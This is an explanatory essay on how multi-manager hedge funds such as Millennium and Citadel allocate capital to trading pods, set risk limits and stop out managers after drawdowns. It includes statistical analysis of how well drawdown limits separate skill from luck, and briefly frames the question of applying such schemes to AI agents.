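# Staged capital allocation and drawdown stops at multi-manager hedge funds, and whether they could govern AI agents

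## What is a multi-manager fund, and how does it divide its capital?

A multi-manager hedge fund divides its capital among many separate trading teams under one central risk office. A hedge fund is a private pool of investors' money whose managers may borrow, trade derivatives (contracts whose value depends on that of another asset) and sell short (sell borrowed securities in the hope of buying them back for less). Most hedge funds trade on the ideas of one manager or a small group. A multi-manager fund, which traders also call a platform or a pod shop, has dozens or hundreds of portfolio managers. Each manager runs one team, or pod, and the firm judges the manager on that team's profit and loss. Israel Englander's Millennium, started in 1989, and Ken Griffin's Citadel, started in 1990, pioneered the form.

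The portfolio managers choose their own trades. According to a November 2026 analysis in the Hindustan Times, the firm constrains them only through the capital it allocates and a strict policy for limiting losses. It gives more capital to managers who make money and shrinks or closes the portfolios of those who lose it. The same scheme might also be able to decide how much money an AI agent controls, where an agent is an AI system that trades or makes payments without a person approving each step. That depends on which of the conditions that make the scheme work for traders also hold for agents.

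### Who trades, who borrows and who holds the money

*Multi-Manager Funds* (Kmetko, 2014), a guide for clients of the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, defines a multi-manager firm as one that gives capital to teams according to their expected performance, largely without regard to what else the fund owns. The press and most industry statistics often call these funds "multi-strategy" funds, though the terms differ a little. A traditional multi-strategy fund also spreads its money over several kinds of trade, but its senior managers set most bonuses by their own judgment or by the whole fund's results. Multi-manager firms tie a portfolio manager's pay much more closely to the results of that manager's own book, the set of positions he or she runs. A portfolio manager who has a good year can therefore collect a large bonus even if the fund loses money.

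Tinworth and Watford (2023), lawyers who advise teams joining and leaving these firms, explain in *Multi-managers* that the firm does everything except portfolio management. It raises money from investors and supplies the systems. The fund also borrows from large banks through their prime brokerage desks, which finance and service hedge funds, and it must repay the loans whether or not the team's trades succeed.

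The cash and securities stay in accounts that belong to the fund, and the portfolio manager only has permission to trade in them. The portfolio manager can lose money by trading but cannot send cash or securities to an outside account, because the firm's operations staff handle payments. Theft would have to happen through a trade, such as buying from an accomplice at an inflated price, which is one reason these firms employ compliance staff. Because the fund holds the assets, the firm can also take capital back easily. It lowers a limit in its own systems and, if the portfolio manager does not sell, somebody else at the firm can. Tinworth and Watford stress how readily firms do this, and describe their reputation as "pretty brutal".

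Much the same is true when the team works outside the firm. Several multi-manager funds now give money to independent managers through separately managed accounts, each of which the manager trades for a single client. Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund hiring slows as multistrategy firms expand external allocations* reported in October 2026 that these accounts give the allocating firm more transparency and control over the investments. An ordinary investor in a hedge fund has far less of both, and may have to wait months or years to withdraw their money.

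The central risk office assigns each book its capital and limits, monitors every book's positions in real time, and may place its own trades to offset a risk that too many books share. Acadian Asset Management's *The Systematic Multi-Strategy Hedge Fund* (2024) notes that such an office can cut risk as fast as the underlying securities can be traded. Acadian sells a rival kind of fund and criticises the multi-manager model on other grounds, so the concession carries some weight. Senior management's role beyond this varies. At four of the firms that Kmetko examined, the founders only hired, set limits and allocated capital. At six others, senior managers also traded, commonly through a "center book" that put more capital behind the teams' best ideas.

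### The basic measures, on one book

A book's *allocated capital* is the most it may deploy, including borrowed money. The fund sets this limit but doesn't transfer that sum to anyone. With $1bn of allocated capital, a portfolio manager who trades shares might buy $500m of some companies and sell short $500m of others.

The firm also sets a *risk budget*, the amount of risk the book may take, through limits on size, volatility, concentration and loss. It needs both numbers because $1bn of short-dated government bonds and $1bn of shares in a dozen biotechnology companies use the same capital but carry very different risks.

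*Volatility* is the standard deviation of the book's returns, stated per year. It measures roughly how far a year's return tends to be from the average. Suppose this book's volatility is 5%, or $50m. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average yearly return above the risk-free rate (what safe government bills pay), divided by the yearly volatility. If this book has a Sharpe ratio of 1, its expected return is 5 percentage points, or $50m a year, above the risk-free rate.

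That is a good book, but it will often lose money over short periods, because expected profit grows in proportion to time while volatility grows only with the square root of time. Over a quarter, the expected profit is a fourth of $50m, or $12.5m, but the volatility is half of $50m, or $25m.

| Period | Expected profit | Volatility | Chance of a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trading day | $0.2m | $3.1m | 47% |
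| One month | $4.2m | $14.4m | 39% |
| One quarter | $12.5m | $25m | 31% |
| One year | $50m | $50m | 16% |

Profit and loss here are measured against the risk-free rate, and the chances assume that returns follow a bell curve and that one period's result does not affect the next. On those assumptions, the book has about a 77% chance of at least one losing quarter in any year. Real books have very bad days more often than a bell curve predicts.

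*Drawdown* is the fall in the book's cumulative profit from its highest point so far. If the book has made $30m by the end of March and has only $10m of that left by the middle of May, it is still in profit for the year, but its drawdown is $20m, or 2% of allocated capital. Many funds begin to cut a book at a drawdown of only about 5%, or $50m here, and may close it at about 7.5%.

### Why the firm wants independent books

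Now suppose the fund runs 100 books like this one, with unrelated results. Their expected profits add up to $5bn a year. Their total volatility grows only with the square root of the number of books, because in any given month some books lose while others gain. The 100 books together therefore have ten times the volatility of one, or $500m. The fund's Sharpe ratio is 10, although no single book has a ratio above 1.

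The case for the structure rests entirely on this arithmetic, and it weakens as soon as the books begin to move together. This is also why the firm dislikes books that follow the stock market. If a hundred portfolio managers simply own shares, they will lose money together when the market falls, just as one large portfolio manager would. An investor can buy that exposure through an index fund for almost nothing.

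Portfolio managers remove market exposure mostly by pairing purchases with short sales. If the market drops 10%, a book that owns $500m of shares and has sold another $500m short loses about $50m on the first group and gains about $50m on the second. The book is left with the difference in return between the shares the manager chose to buy and those they chose to short, and the firm pays the manager to produce that difference.

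Some evidence suggests that the firms have managed this. Kmetko compared the ten largest multi-manager funds with the ten largest traditional multi-strategy funds from 2003 to mid-2013. The multi-manager funds followed world share prices less closely in the later years and had shorter, shallower drawdowns in turbulent markets, partly because they avoided securities that were hard to sell. However, comparing the largest funds favours those that survived and grew, and Kmetko warned that the sample was small and that the data came from the managers.

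Multi-strategy funds also did better in the year to June 2026, returning 12.1% on average with volatility of 6.2%, against 7% and 11.3% for hedge funds in general, according to Goldman Sachs data in Hedgeweek's *Multistrategy hedge continue to see strong allocation*. If cash paid 4%, a round figure for illustration, the Sharpe ratios would be about 1.3 and 0.3. The five-year record is probably a better guide. Both groups returned 7.8% a year over that period, but multi-strategy funds were less volatile (6.7% against 11.8%).

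### Why leverage makes small losses matter

Because their volatility is so low, these funds can and do borrow heavily. The research firm PivotalPath found that the six largest multi-pod platforms ran positions worth eight to 14 times their investors' money, as Hedgeweek's *Multistrategy hedge funds face rising risks from leverage and crowded trades* reported in November 2026.

If the imaginary fund has leverage of ten, its 100 books of $1bn rest on $10bn from investors, or $100m per book. A 5% loss on one book costs $50m, which is half of the investors' money behind that book but only 0.5% of their money in the whole fund, and the other 99 books can absorb it. But a loss of just 1% on every book at once costs $1bn, a tenth of the investors' money. If the books simply owned shares, a 10% fall in the market would wipe out all of the investors' money. Lenders may also demand more collateral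 as losses mount, which can force the fund to sell before it would choose to.

The example's volatility of $500m on $10bn, or 5%, is close to that of real funds, but its expected profit of $5bn, or 50% a year, is too high. Millennium returned 10.5% in 2025 and Citadel 10.2%, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium and Citadel post double digit 2025 gains*. Costs explain a good part of the gap. Most of these firms pass their expenses, including traders' pay, on to investors, and Acadian cites an estimate that investors keep only 41 cents of each dollar the traders make. At that rate, investors in the example would still earn about 20% a year. The rest of the gap must come from real books earning less or taking less risk than the one in the example, so a portfolio manager with a lasting Sharpe ratio of 1 is probably better than the typical one.

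### How large the industry is

PivotalPath estimated that the ten largest multi-strategy firms had about $2.2tn in gross assets, including borrowed money, at the end of 2025, more than triple the 2018 figure. Investors had supplied $360bn of that, so their average leverage was about six times. By Kmetko's count, the ten largest multi-manager funds managed roughly $100bn in mid-2013.

All hedge funds together had $5.6tn of assets in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the firm HFR cited in Reuters' *Hedge funds are a top draw in Asia*. The International Monetary Fund estimated the industry's gross assets at about $13tn early in the year, according to Market Business News' *Crowded hedge fund trades can deepen market falls, IMF research finds*. The ten firms hold around 6% of investors' money and around 17% of gross assets. These shares are rough because the dates and definitions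 do not match exactly, but leverage clearly gives the firms a much larger presence in markets than their investors' money alone would.

Millennium is the largest employer among them. eFinancialCareers' *Multistrategy hedge funds' 2025 hiring (and firing) laid bare in ADV filings* took headcounts from the firms' annual regulatory filings and found 6,670 people at Millennium, nearly twice as many as at Steve Cohen's Point72 and more than twice as many as at Citadel. Other well-known firms are Balyasny, Schonfeld, ExodusPoint, Verition, Walleye and Jain Global, which launched in 2024. Many of their employees do not trade. Investment professionals make up 56% of the staff at Jain Global and 36% at Walleye.

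Team numbers are harder to establish than headcounts. Peak Frameworks, a secondary source, listed more than 320 investment teams and about $79bn of assets at Millennium in September 2025, or some $250m of investors' money per team. At the leverage PivotalPath found among pod platforms, an average team would run between $2bn and $3.5bn, so the $1bn book above is fairly small. Multi-strategy firms also allocate money to outside managers. They had $47bn with these managers by mid-2026, up from $34bn a year before. The allocations averaged nearly $190m, which implies about 250 mandates.

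## How does a trader gain and lose capital?

A portfolio manager needs a good track record to get a job at another multi-manager fund, says a headhunter in eFinancialCareers' *Hedge fund Millennium spells out why zombie portfolio managers exist*. The manager's old contract may also forbid work for a competitor for some months, and the new firm may pay for that time and for any bonus the manager gives up by leaving. John Curtice, a macro trader (one who bets on economy-wide prices such as interest rates and currencies), left ExodusPoint in February 2023, spent about a year out of the market and then joined Millennium. His package was allegedly worth $50m, according to eFinancialCareers' *32-year-old macro trader leaves $50m hedge fund job with possible clawback risk*.

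### The first allocation

Curtice reportedly started with $2bn of allocated capital. The other first allocations on record went to managers outside the firm. Bloomberg's *Millennium Pulls Out of Hedge Fund It Backed With $1.5 Billion* (2024) reported that Millennium gave that sum in 2021 to Meridiem, the stock-picking fund of a former Citadel portfolio manager. Millennium later gave $500m to Pamalican, a new Hong Kong firm whose founder had spent 17 years at Goldman Sachs, according to Hedgeweek. None of these managers started small, and Millennium apparently accepted their careers elsewhere in place of its own trial period.

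But the press reports allocations because they are large, so these three are a poor guide to what an ordinary new manager gets. There seem to be no public figures for that, and the indirect evidence is thin. According to Bloomberg's *Singapore's GIC Pulls $250 Million From Hedge Fund Jain Global* (2026), Jain Global had about $5bn invested across 50 teams at the end of 2025. That averages $100m per team, which seems to be investors' money before any borrowing. *Risk Management Inside a Pod* (Quant Enthusiasts, 2026) puts a typical manager at $50m to $200m including borrowed money, far less than the earlier estimate for the average Millennium team.

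Quant Enthusiasts, an anonymous newsletter, is one of the few sources that gives figures for rules the firms keep private, but its figures need to be treated with caution. One of its examples is a manager whose book has a volatility of 2% a day, or about 32% a year, which is several times the volatility of any multi-manager fund described so far.

A new manager can also lose the capital quickly. Israel Englander is known for firing people after only a week or two at Millennium, according to Institutional Investor's *Izzy Englander’s Growth Strategy for Millennium*, an older profile from when the firm had a little over 800 staff. He gave the example of a trader who claims never to have had five losing days in a row and then, within a month of arriving, loses money eight days in a row. Eight days of results are weak evidence of skill, but they can be enough to make the trader's claim about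 past performance look false.

### How an allocation grows

The firms don't seem to publish a schedule for enlarging an allocation either, so outsiders can't tell how many profitable quarters a manager needs, or whether success typically increases a manager's capital by 20% or doubles it. Quant Enthusiasts says only that the central office moves capital toward the books with the highest Sharpe ratios and the least correlation with the rest of the fund. That fits the arithmetic of independent books, but it doesn't give managers a rule they could check.

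Citadel has described its process in more detail than most firms. *Hedge fund of the year* (2023), an award profile by the trade publication Risk.net, drew on an interview with Joanna Welsh, Citadel's chief risk officer. She chairs a committee of senior executives that assigns each manager a "volatility allocation" for the year, which limits the size of the manager's book. A manager with a $50m allocation can run $1bn of positions whose volatility is 5%, or $500m of positions whose volatility is 10%. If markets become twice as volatile, a manager who is already at the limit must sell half the book or get permission to exceed the limit, even if the book hasn't lost money.

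Managers who find an exceptional trade can ask for more capital. Ken Griffin and other senior executives then review the research, ask whether the manager has thought through the possible losses, and decide how much more risk the firm can comfortably carry. Welsh said they always attach conditions, including a drawdown limit and checkpoints that the market must meet for the trade to continue, such as a given level of gas in storage. The extra capital is therefore only for that trade, and a long record of profits is not enough to get it.

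An allocation may also grow simply because the firm has more money to place. Early in 2026, as part of its own capital raising, Millennium added $300m to its account with Engineers Gate, an outside quantitative firm. Bloomberg's *Millennium and Engineers Gate Wind Down Hedge Fund Partnership* (2026) reported that the two had ended their partnership by the end of March.

Markets limit growth too, so a manager can be good enough to deserve more capital and still be unable to use it. Fundamental Edge's *Capacity Constraints at Multi-Manager Funds*, an essay by a practitioner, gives the example of a mature $2.5bn book with 40 stocks held and 80 sold short. The average holding is $31m, and about $125m of the average company's shares trade each day. If the manager sells no more than 3% of a day's trading, to avoid pushing the price down, selling an average holding takes about eight days. Doubling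 the book would raise that to nearly 17.

Allocating capital slowly also costs the fund money. Jain Global raised $5.3bn but had only about $2bn of it invested at the start of 2025. Its traders made about $750m that year, but because the fund was already paying for hundreds of staff, investors received only about a quarter of the gains, a return of 3.7%.

### The limits a manager works within each day

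The risk office's checks begin before a trade goes through. Citadel's risk centre displays the status of pre-trade checks for all of the firm's businesses, according to *Buy-side risk manager of the year*, Risk.net's profile for its 2019 awards. Citadel says its risk group operates independently of the investment team and reports directly to the chief executive.

Quant Enthusiasts gives typical limits for a book of shares. On the $1bn book described earlier, they would work out as follows:

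- no more than $10m to $30m in any one company (1% to 3% of the book)
- no more than $50m to $150m in any one industry (5% to 15%)
- no more than $100m between the value of the shares bought and the value of those sold short (10%)
- no position larger than 5% to 10% of an average day's trading in that share

The last of these is hard to reconcile with Fundamental Edge's example, in which the average holding is about 25% of a day's trading volume. Firms probably differ, and the newsletter may be describing the stricter ones.

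Citadel also requires managers who trade shares to keep their portfolios "beta neutral", or free of market exposure. A minimum proportion of each portfolio's risk must come from factors specific to individual companies, and managers may hold only a limited percentage in exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares. In several businesses, the firm caps the ratio of a portfolio's loss in a stress test to its ordinary volatility.

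That ratio matters because volatility alone can miss tail risk, the chance of a rare loss much larger than the ordinary record suggests. Two books could both have a volatility of $50m and similar daily results for years, even if one would lose $100m in a market crisis and the other $400m. A cap on the ratio at, say, four would stop the riskier book before the crisis, while a rule triggered by losses could stop it only after losses had begun.

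### The cut and the stop-out

The Wall Street Journal reported Millennium's loss rule in 2024, and most later accounts repeat it. According to eFinancialCareers' summary of the report, Millennium takes away half the capital of a manager who loses $50m out of $1bn, and will probably fire one who loses $75m. The Wealth Advisor's summary of the same report adds that the firm occasionally makes exceptions. Millennium declined to comment when eFinancialCareers later restated the rule.

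In the example $1bn book, the manager reaches the cut threshold after losing $50m, which is one year's volatility. The manager then has $500m to trade and can lose another $25m before the stop-out. That is 5% of the smaller book, the same proportion as before. If the firm had left the whole $1bn in place, the remaining $25m would be only 2.5% of the book, and an ordinary bad quarter could use it up. Halving the book therefore protects the fund and gives the manager more time.

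Some accounts describe the second threshold as "another 2.5%", which could be misread as 2.5% of the remaining $500m, or $12.5m. The Journal's dollar figures show that both percentages are of the original allocation.

Neither threshold guarantees a limit on losses, because the firm acts only when a loss reaches a given size, and prices can jump before it finishes selling. In February 2025 two Millennium teams lost around $900m, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium posts rare monthly loss amid index rebalancing trades*. That would be a 7.5% loss if the teams had $12bn of allocated capital between them. They may have had that much, but if they had much less, either the losses ran well past the threshold or the firm chose not to enforce it.

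### A loss measured from where?

The press accounts give the loss as a share of the capital allocated, but they don't give the point it is measured from. That could be the book's highest profit so far, the start of the year or the day the manager first received capital, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a manager received $1bn at the start of last year, made $50m that year and another $40m by the end of March, and has lost $60m since. The manager is down 6% from the peak and 2% for this year, but up 3% since first receiving capital.

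| Loss measured from | Result so far | Share of $1bn | What happens at a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| The highest point so far | $60m down | -6% | The firm halves the capital |
| The start of this year | $20m down | -2% | Nothing |
| The first allocation | $30m up | +3% | Nothing |

Quant Enthusiasts says that firms measure losses from the highest point, which would make the loss a drawdown in the strict sense. This is the harshest version for the manager, because past profits never build up a cushion. It makes sense for the fund, because its investors have already counted the $40m as theirs when they lose it in April and May. But the newsletter is a weak source, and the only one that explicitly describes this method. A firm might instead reset the high point each January, since it settles bonuses annually.

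The choice of denominator can matter just as much. Millennium counted its account with Engineers Gate as a $3.6bn allocation, which included leverage, while Engineers Gate put the same account at about $1.5bn. A $75m loss would be about 2% of the larger figure and 5% of the smaller. Bloomberg's sources attributed the gap to different internal measures, and the reports don't say whether a loss limit applied to either one. If a contract sets a percentage limit without defining both the starting point and the denominator, the parties can disagree about whether a loss has reached it.

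### Staying on after a loss

Many losses are too small to end a manager's job, but the firm still carries them forward against later performance pay. Millennium states in a regulatory filing, quoted by eFinancialCareers, that past losses "must be made up before performance-based compensation becomes payable in subsequent years". Headhunters told eFinancialCareers that it is also standard at multi-manager funds for most managers' salaries to count as an advance against their share of future profits.

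According to the trader Brent Donnelly, someone who loses $10m for a bank one year starts the next with no loss to make up. At a hedge fund, the same trader must make back the $10m, then cover their salary and the other costs of the seat, before earning any bonus.

Halving a manager's capital doubles the time needed to recover a loss. At full size, the example book could expect to recover a $50m loss in about a year. At half size, its expected profit is $25m a year, so recovery takes about two years. The manager works for salary alone during that time, and a further loss of $25m probably ends the job. Millennium may restore the capital earlier if results improve, but there is no public account of when it does so.

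Headhunters use the term "zombie" for portfolio managers who would like to leave but have a recent loss, so no rival wants to hire them. They usually don't have to pay back earlier bonuses. Millennium states in its filings that there is "generally no clawback" for past losses, although some of its former managers told eFinancialCareers that clawbacks are common.

Balyasny's 2024 brochure for investors describes a related system in which managers receive advances during the year, and the firm subtracts these from their performance fees at year-end. If the advances exceed the fees, the firm carries the shortfall into the following year. The same terms cover outside managers, who receive larger advances. A manager's debt can therefore include pay already received as well as trading losses.

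### How the firms differ

Millennium has a reputation for strictness because its reported rule specifies numbers. According to eFinancialCareers, Balyasny claims to be "more conversational about losses". On the *Risk* page of its website, Balyasny promises each manager customised guidelines, a dedicated partner on the risk team and "ongoing two-way dialogue". The page is advertising, partly aimed at managers Balyasny would like to hire, and it does not rule out a fixed loss limit. Quant Enthusiasts claims that Balyasny and Point72 both have loss thresholds of their own.

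Citadel has no strict stop-loss, according to eFinancialCareers. Welsh's public remarks partly fit this. In Risk.net's profile for the 2019 awards, she said that small, continuous adjustments work better than "major reactive corrections". A firm that works this way would trim a book's risk many times before its losses reached 5%, so it would have less need for a large cut at a fixed threshold.

Welsh went further in the Milken Institute's *Public Market Alpha in Volatile Market Conditions*, a panel discussion in May 2026. Asked how Citadel coped with the market turbulence of March and April, she said that when correlations shift, the firm doesn't add an offsetting trade and accepts that its risk will go up. "If we believe in those positions, we're going to run them," she said. She added that the role of Citadel's commodities and macro businesses is to take large risks when they see an advantage,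 while her own group stays "utterly paranoid about it all the time".

This differs from a rule that cuts the book whatever anyone believes about it. But Welsh was describing how the firm handles shifting correlations, not how it treats a manager who has just lost 5%, and she gave no loss threshold. Quant Enthusiasts says that Citadel does have thresholds, which are somewhat looser than Millennium's and vary by team and strategy. Both accounts could be right if Citadel sets a limit for each manager rather than one for the whole firm.

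Managers are not necessarily better off when the firm uses its discretion instead of a published loss threshold. A manager who is down 3% knows how much room is left if there is a threshold, but a firm without one can act at any time. A headhunter who praised Millennium told eFinancialCareers that other firms stop managers out "before they've even breached their risk limits". Some managers who lost their jobs at Walleye claimed that they had been performing well and that the firm had only changed how it divided capital between strategies, but Walleye disputes this.

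### John Curtice and the limits that are not about losses

Even at Millennium, a manager can lose his job well before reaching the loss threshold. Curtice left within a year of joining. As his results slipped from an early peak, the firm cut his allocation from $2bn to $1.5bn, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium axes star trader after less than a year*. His net loss was in the low single digits, presumably in percent, and a loss of 1% to 3% on $2bn would be $20m to $60m. Under the rule the Journal reported, he could have lost $100m before a cut and $150m before he was likely to be fired.

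The sources agree that Curtice did not reach a stop-loss threshold and that he took more risk than Millennium wanted. Hedgeweek wrote that he repeatedly exceeded his risk limits, while Bloomberg, according to eFinancialCareers, wrote that he exceeded "guidance" on them and that the firm had several discussions with him. All of this comes from unnamed people, and neither Curtice nor Millennium has given a public account.

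If the reports are accurate, Millennium enforces the risk budget separately from its loss limits, and a manager can break it without losing much money. That is sensible, because a book that takes twice its permitted risk may still be in profit or only slightly down when the risk office notices, whereas a stop takes effect only after a large loss. The case also suggests that the firm does not always cut capital by the well-known half, since it took away a quarter of Curtice's capital, apparently before his loss reached 5%.

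His case is also a clue to how the firm measures losses. His results had first risen to a peak, so his fall from that peak must have been larger than his net loss. For example, if he was up 2% at his best and down 3% when he left, his drawdown was 5%. Either his numbers were smaller than these or Millennium was not measuring from the peak, but the published figures are too vague to show which.

### When the manager works outside the firm

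An outside manager can lose its allocation from Millennium and stay in business. In November 2026 Millennium was withdrawing more than $1bn from Troluce Capital Advisors, which trades on events such as mergers, and $500m from Axebrook Capital. Hedgeweek's *Millennium withdraws $1.5bn from external hedge funds following losses*, citing Bloomberg, reported that losses at both firms had prompted the decision and that both expected to continue operating. These sums include leverage, so the withdrawals may involve much less than $1.5bn of investors' cash. Nobody has published the size of the losses, so it is impossible to say whether the 7.5% threshold, or any fixed threshold, applied.

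Dozens of Millennium's more than 370 teams now work outside the firm, and Millennium may withdraw its capital from them even if they haven't lost money. It withdrew its $500m from Pamalican eight months after trading began. Hedgeweek didn't mention a loss, but reported that volatile markets and a shortage of new share offerings had hurt the kind of trade Pamalican specialised in. Pamalican had no other clients, so it had to look for new investors to replace the whole sum.

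The terms of an account determine how quickly Millennium can withdraw its money. At Meridiem it had agreed to a lock-up, a period when it could not withdraw, and it left when that ended. Engineers Gate wanted Millennium to accept the same terms as its other investors, which allowed quarterly withdrawals that could be frozen in a crisis. The two firms couldn't agree and ended the account. Bloomberg's sources gave the withdrawal terms as the reason, though Engineers Gate's own fund was down about 7% for the year at the time.

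Even Jain Global, a firm built as a rival, was preparing by May 2026 to return its investors' money and trade only for Millennium, as the moderator of the Milken Institute panel noted.

### How many leave

Between 15% and 20% of people leave Millennium every year, typically after a stop-out, according to the Journal's report as relayed by eFinancialCareers. The figure can hardly refer to the whole staff, since most of them do not run a book and so cannot be stopped out. If it refers to portfolio managers and their teams, a firm with 370 teams would lose 55 to 75 of them a year. At a steady rate, half of any year's new managers would be gone after about three to four years. New managers probably leave faster, since they have had less time to earn the firm's patience.

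"Typically" may also be too strong. Pamalican, Engineers Gate and Curtice all parted from Millennium without a reported stop-out, although the press tends to report unusual cases. Many other exits have no public explanation. In November 2026 newmoney's *Τριγμοί στα hedge funds*, a Greek report that cites Bloomberg, named two more credit teams leaving Millennium for unknown reasons. It also named a senior credit trader who had left less than six months after moving his own hedge fund into the firm. The departures came amid heavy market losses, when several large platforms were laying off loss-making teams, according to Reuters' *Tech selloff wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting risk cuts and layoffs* (2026).

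## How well does a drawdown separate skill from luck?

Luck can give an unskilled portfolio manager a good year or a skilled one a bad year, so a firm that judges managers by profit and loss will sometimes dismiss skilled ones. It makes fewer mistakes if it can wait longer before judging. The usual measure of a record is its t-statistic, the average return divided by its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). For a trading record, this is roughly the Sharpe ratio multiplied by the square root of the number of years. Researchers conventionally treat a value of 2 as reasonable evidence that a result is more than luck, since a manager with no skill has about a 2% chance of scoring that high.

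A manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 therefore needs four years to reach a t-statistic of 2. With a ratio of 0.5 it takes 16 years, and with a ratio of 2 it takes one. At Millennium's reported turnover, about half of new managers would be gone within four years, and few AI models stay in service that long.

Even four years is optimistic, because only half of managers with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 will have reached a t-statistic of 2 by then. For nine out of ten to pass, the firm would have to wait nearly 11 years. Recording profits daily instead of monthly doesn't shorten the wait. It improves the estimate of volatility, but the estimated average return depends only on the total profit and the time it took to earn.

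*Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion* (Landolfi, 2026) puts the standard error of a measured Sharpe ratio of 1 at about 0.7 after three years, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.7. Landolfi's formula is cautious, and the simple rule above would give a standard error of about 0.6. If the measured ratio is only 0.5, he finds about one chance in five that the true ratio is negative.

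The problem gets worse when a firm picks the best of many records. The slides *Advances in Quantitative Meta-Strategies* (López de Prado, 2015) give a formula for the highest Sharpe ratio to expect among managers with no skill. Among 100 such managers with one year of results each, the best is expected to have a ratio of about 2.5.

In his example, an analyst tries 100 independent strategies and finds one with a Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 days, or about five years. Correcting for the number of tries and for a tendency to occasional large losses gives a 90% probability that the strategy's true ratio is above zero, which is short of the example's 95% threshold. With only 46 tries, the same record would have passed. A firm that hires on past records rarely knows how many tries produced them, or whether a trader has arranged the record to look good.

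### How soon a good manager reaches the stop

A loss limit acts much faster than this. To see how fast, suppose that a book earns money at a steady average rate, that its volatility is constant and that one day's result does not affect the next. Mathematicians call this Brownian motion with drift. Landriault, Li and Zhang (2014), in *On the Frequency of Drawdowns for Brownian Motion Processes*, give the average time until the first drawdown of a given size, building on work that H. M. Taylor published in 1975. With the Sharpe ratio as S, the drawdown as d and the yearly volatility as s, their formula becomes:

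expected years = (eˣ − x − 1) / (2S²), where x = 2Sd/s

For a manager with no skill, S is zero and the expected time is (d/s)². The $1bn book from the first section has 5% volatility and a stop-out at 7.5%. If its Sharpe ratio is 1, x is 3 and the expected time is (20.1 − 4) / 2, or about eight years. The table also gives the median time and the share of managers who reach the stop within one, three and five years, on the same assumptions. It does not yet account for the halving at 5%.

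| Sharpe ratio | Average time to a 7.5% drawdown | Median time | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 years | 1.7 years | 27% | 75% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 4.0 years | 2.9 years | 15% | 52% | 73% |
| 1 | 8.0 years | 5.7 years | 7% | 29% | 45% |
| 2 | 50 years | 34 years | 1% | 5% | 9% |

The stop favours skill, since a manager with none reaches it on average three or four times sooner than one with a Sharpe ratio of 1. But the averages are misleading, because a few very long careers raise them. Nearly half of the managers with a ratio of 1 reach the stop within five years, even though their average is eight. In Landolfi's simulations, which give similar results, the median strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 has a worst drawdown of 1.37 times its yearly volatility within five years, which would be 6.9% on this book. One in ten has a drawdown of at least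 10.8%.

The early exits happen because drawdown measures only the loss from the book's latest high, so earlier gains give no protection. At each new high the drawdown returns to zero, and a manager with ten good years is then exactly as likely to hit the stop in the next year as a newcomer of equal skill. For a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1, the risk of hitting the stop settles at about 12% a year.

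Landriault and colleagues show that the highest profit a book reaches before its stop-out follows an exponential distribution, which has many small values and a few very large ones. With a ratio of 1, the highest profit on this book averages $480m, but one manager in ten reaches the stop without ever having been more than $50m ahead.

Suppose a fund hires 100 managers, half with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and half with no skill, and removes any manager whose drawdown reaches 7.5%. After three years it has removed about 38 of the unskilled managers and 14 of the skilled ones. Three-quarters of the 48 who remain are skilled, up from half at the start, but more than a quarter of the managers it removed were also skilled.

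If the fund cared only about finding skill, it would do better to let everyone trade for the full three years and then dismiss those who had made less than about $100m in total above the risk-free rate. It would lose the same 14 skilled managers but remove 44 of the unskilled ones. However, this would expose the fund to very large losses in the meantime, and the main purpose of a stop is to prevent those.

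The result also depends heavily on volatility. At a volatility of 10%, a manager with a Sharpe ratio of 1 reaches a 7.5% drawdown in about one year on average. A manager with no skill takes more than twice as long to reach it at a volatility of 5%, and about six years at 3%. A firm can therefore use the same percentage threshold to compare managers' skill only if it also controls each manager's volatility, as Citadel does with its yearly volatility allocations.

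### Checking once and checking every day

In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?* (2017), Rej, Seager and Bouchaud of Capital Fund Management, a quantitative investment firm in Paris, ask how deep or long a strategy's current drawdown must be before its assumed Sharpe ratio looks doubtful to its manager. They consider a strategy that has run for ten years and set each limit so that a strategy that really has that ratio would be beyond it only 5% of the time. They find that the depth limit is about 1.5 times the yearly volatility divided by the Sharpe ratio, and the length limit is about 2.14 years divided by the square of the ratio.

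For a book with a Sharpe ratio of 1 and volatility of 5%, this gives a depth of 7.5%, the same as Millennium's reported stop-out, and a length of a little over two years. A drawdown of 5%, Millennium's first threshold, would be reason to doubt only a manager who claims a ratio of 1.5 or more.

A good manager has a 5% chance of being beyond the 7.5% limit on a given day. But a risk office checks every day and acts the first time the book crosses the limit, and the chance of that happening within five years is 45%, by the table above. So despite the match, the threshold is not a statistical test with a 5% error rate.

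Rej and colleagues also caution that a drawdown beyond the limit could come from bad luck or from a Sharpe ratio lower than the manager thought, and that their test can't distinguish between the two. The model itself could be wrong too, for instance because returns have more extreme days than a bell curve implies.

The speed of the loss can help the firm check this last possibility. For a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, they find that a drawdown at the 5% limit is very unlikely to have begun less than two months earlier. On the example book, that drawdown would be a loss of just under 5%. If a book with that ratio loses that much in a week, the firm has probably misjudged its volatility.

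Their limits on drawdown length are long even for a modest strategy. With a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, there is a 5% chance that the strategy will end ten years in a drawdown that has already lasted at least seven years. No multi-manager fund is known to wait that long, and the manager would earn no performance pay during the drawdown.

### Measuring from the peak

The point from which a firm measures losses has a large effect on how many good managers it dismisses. On the same assumptions as before, these are the chances of a 7.5% loss within five years:

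| Loss measured from | No skill | Sharpe ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The highest point so far | 92% | 45% |
| The start of each year | 51% | 10% |
| The first allocation | 50% | 5% |

If the firm measures from the first allocation, the good manager has about a 5% chance of ever reaching the threshold. Landriault and colleagues prove that if it measures from the peak instead, every book eventually reaches the threshold, however skilled its manager. *On the Maximum Drawdown of a Brownian Motion* (2004) shows that a profitable book's worst drawdown keeps growing as its record lengthens, though very slowly, with the logarithm of time.

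On these figures, measuring from the peak looks like a poor way to identify skill. If skill never changed, the firm could ignore drawdowns when judging it, because total profit and the length of the record would contain all the evidence.

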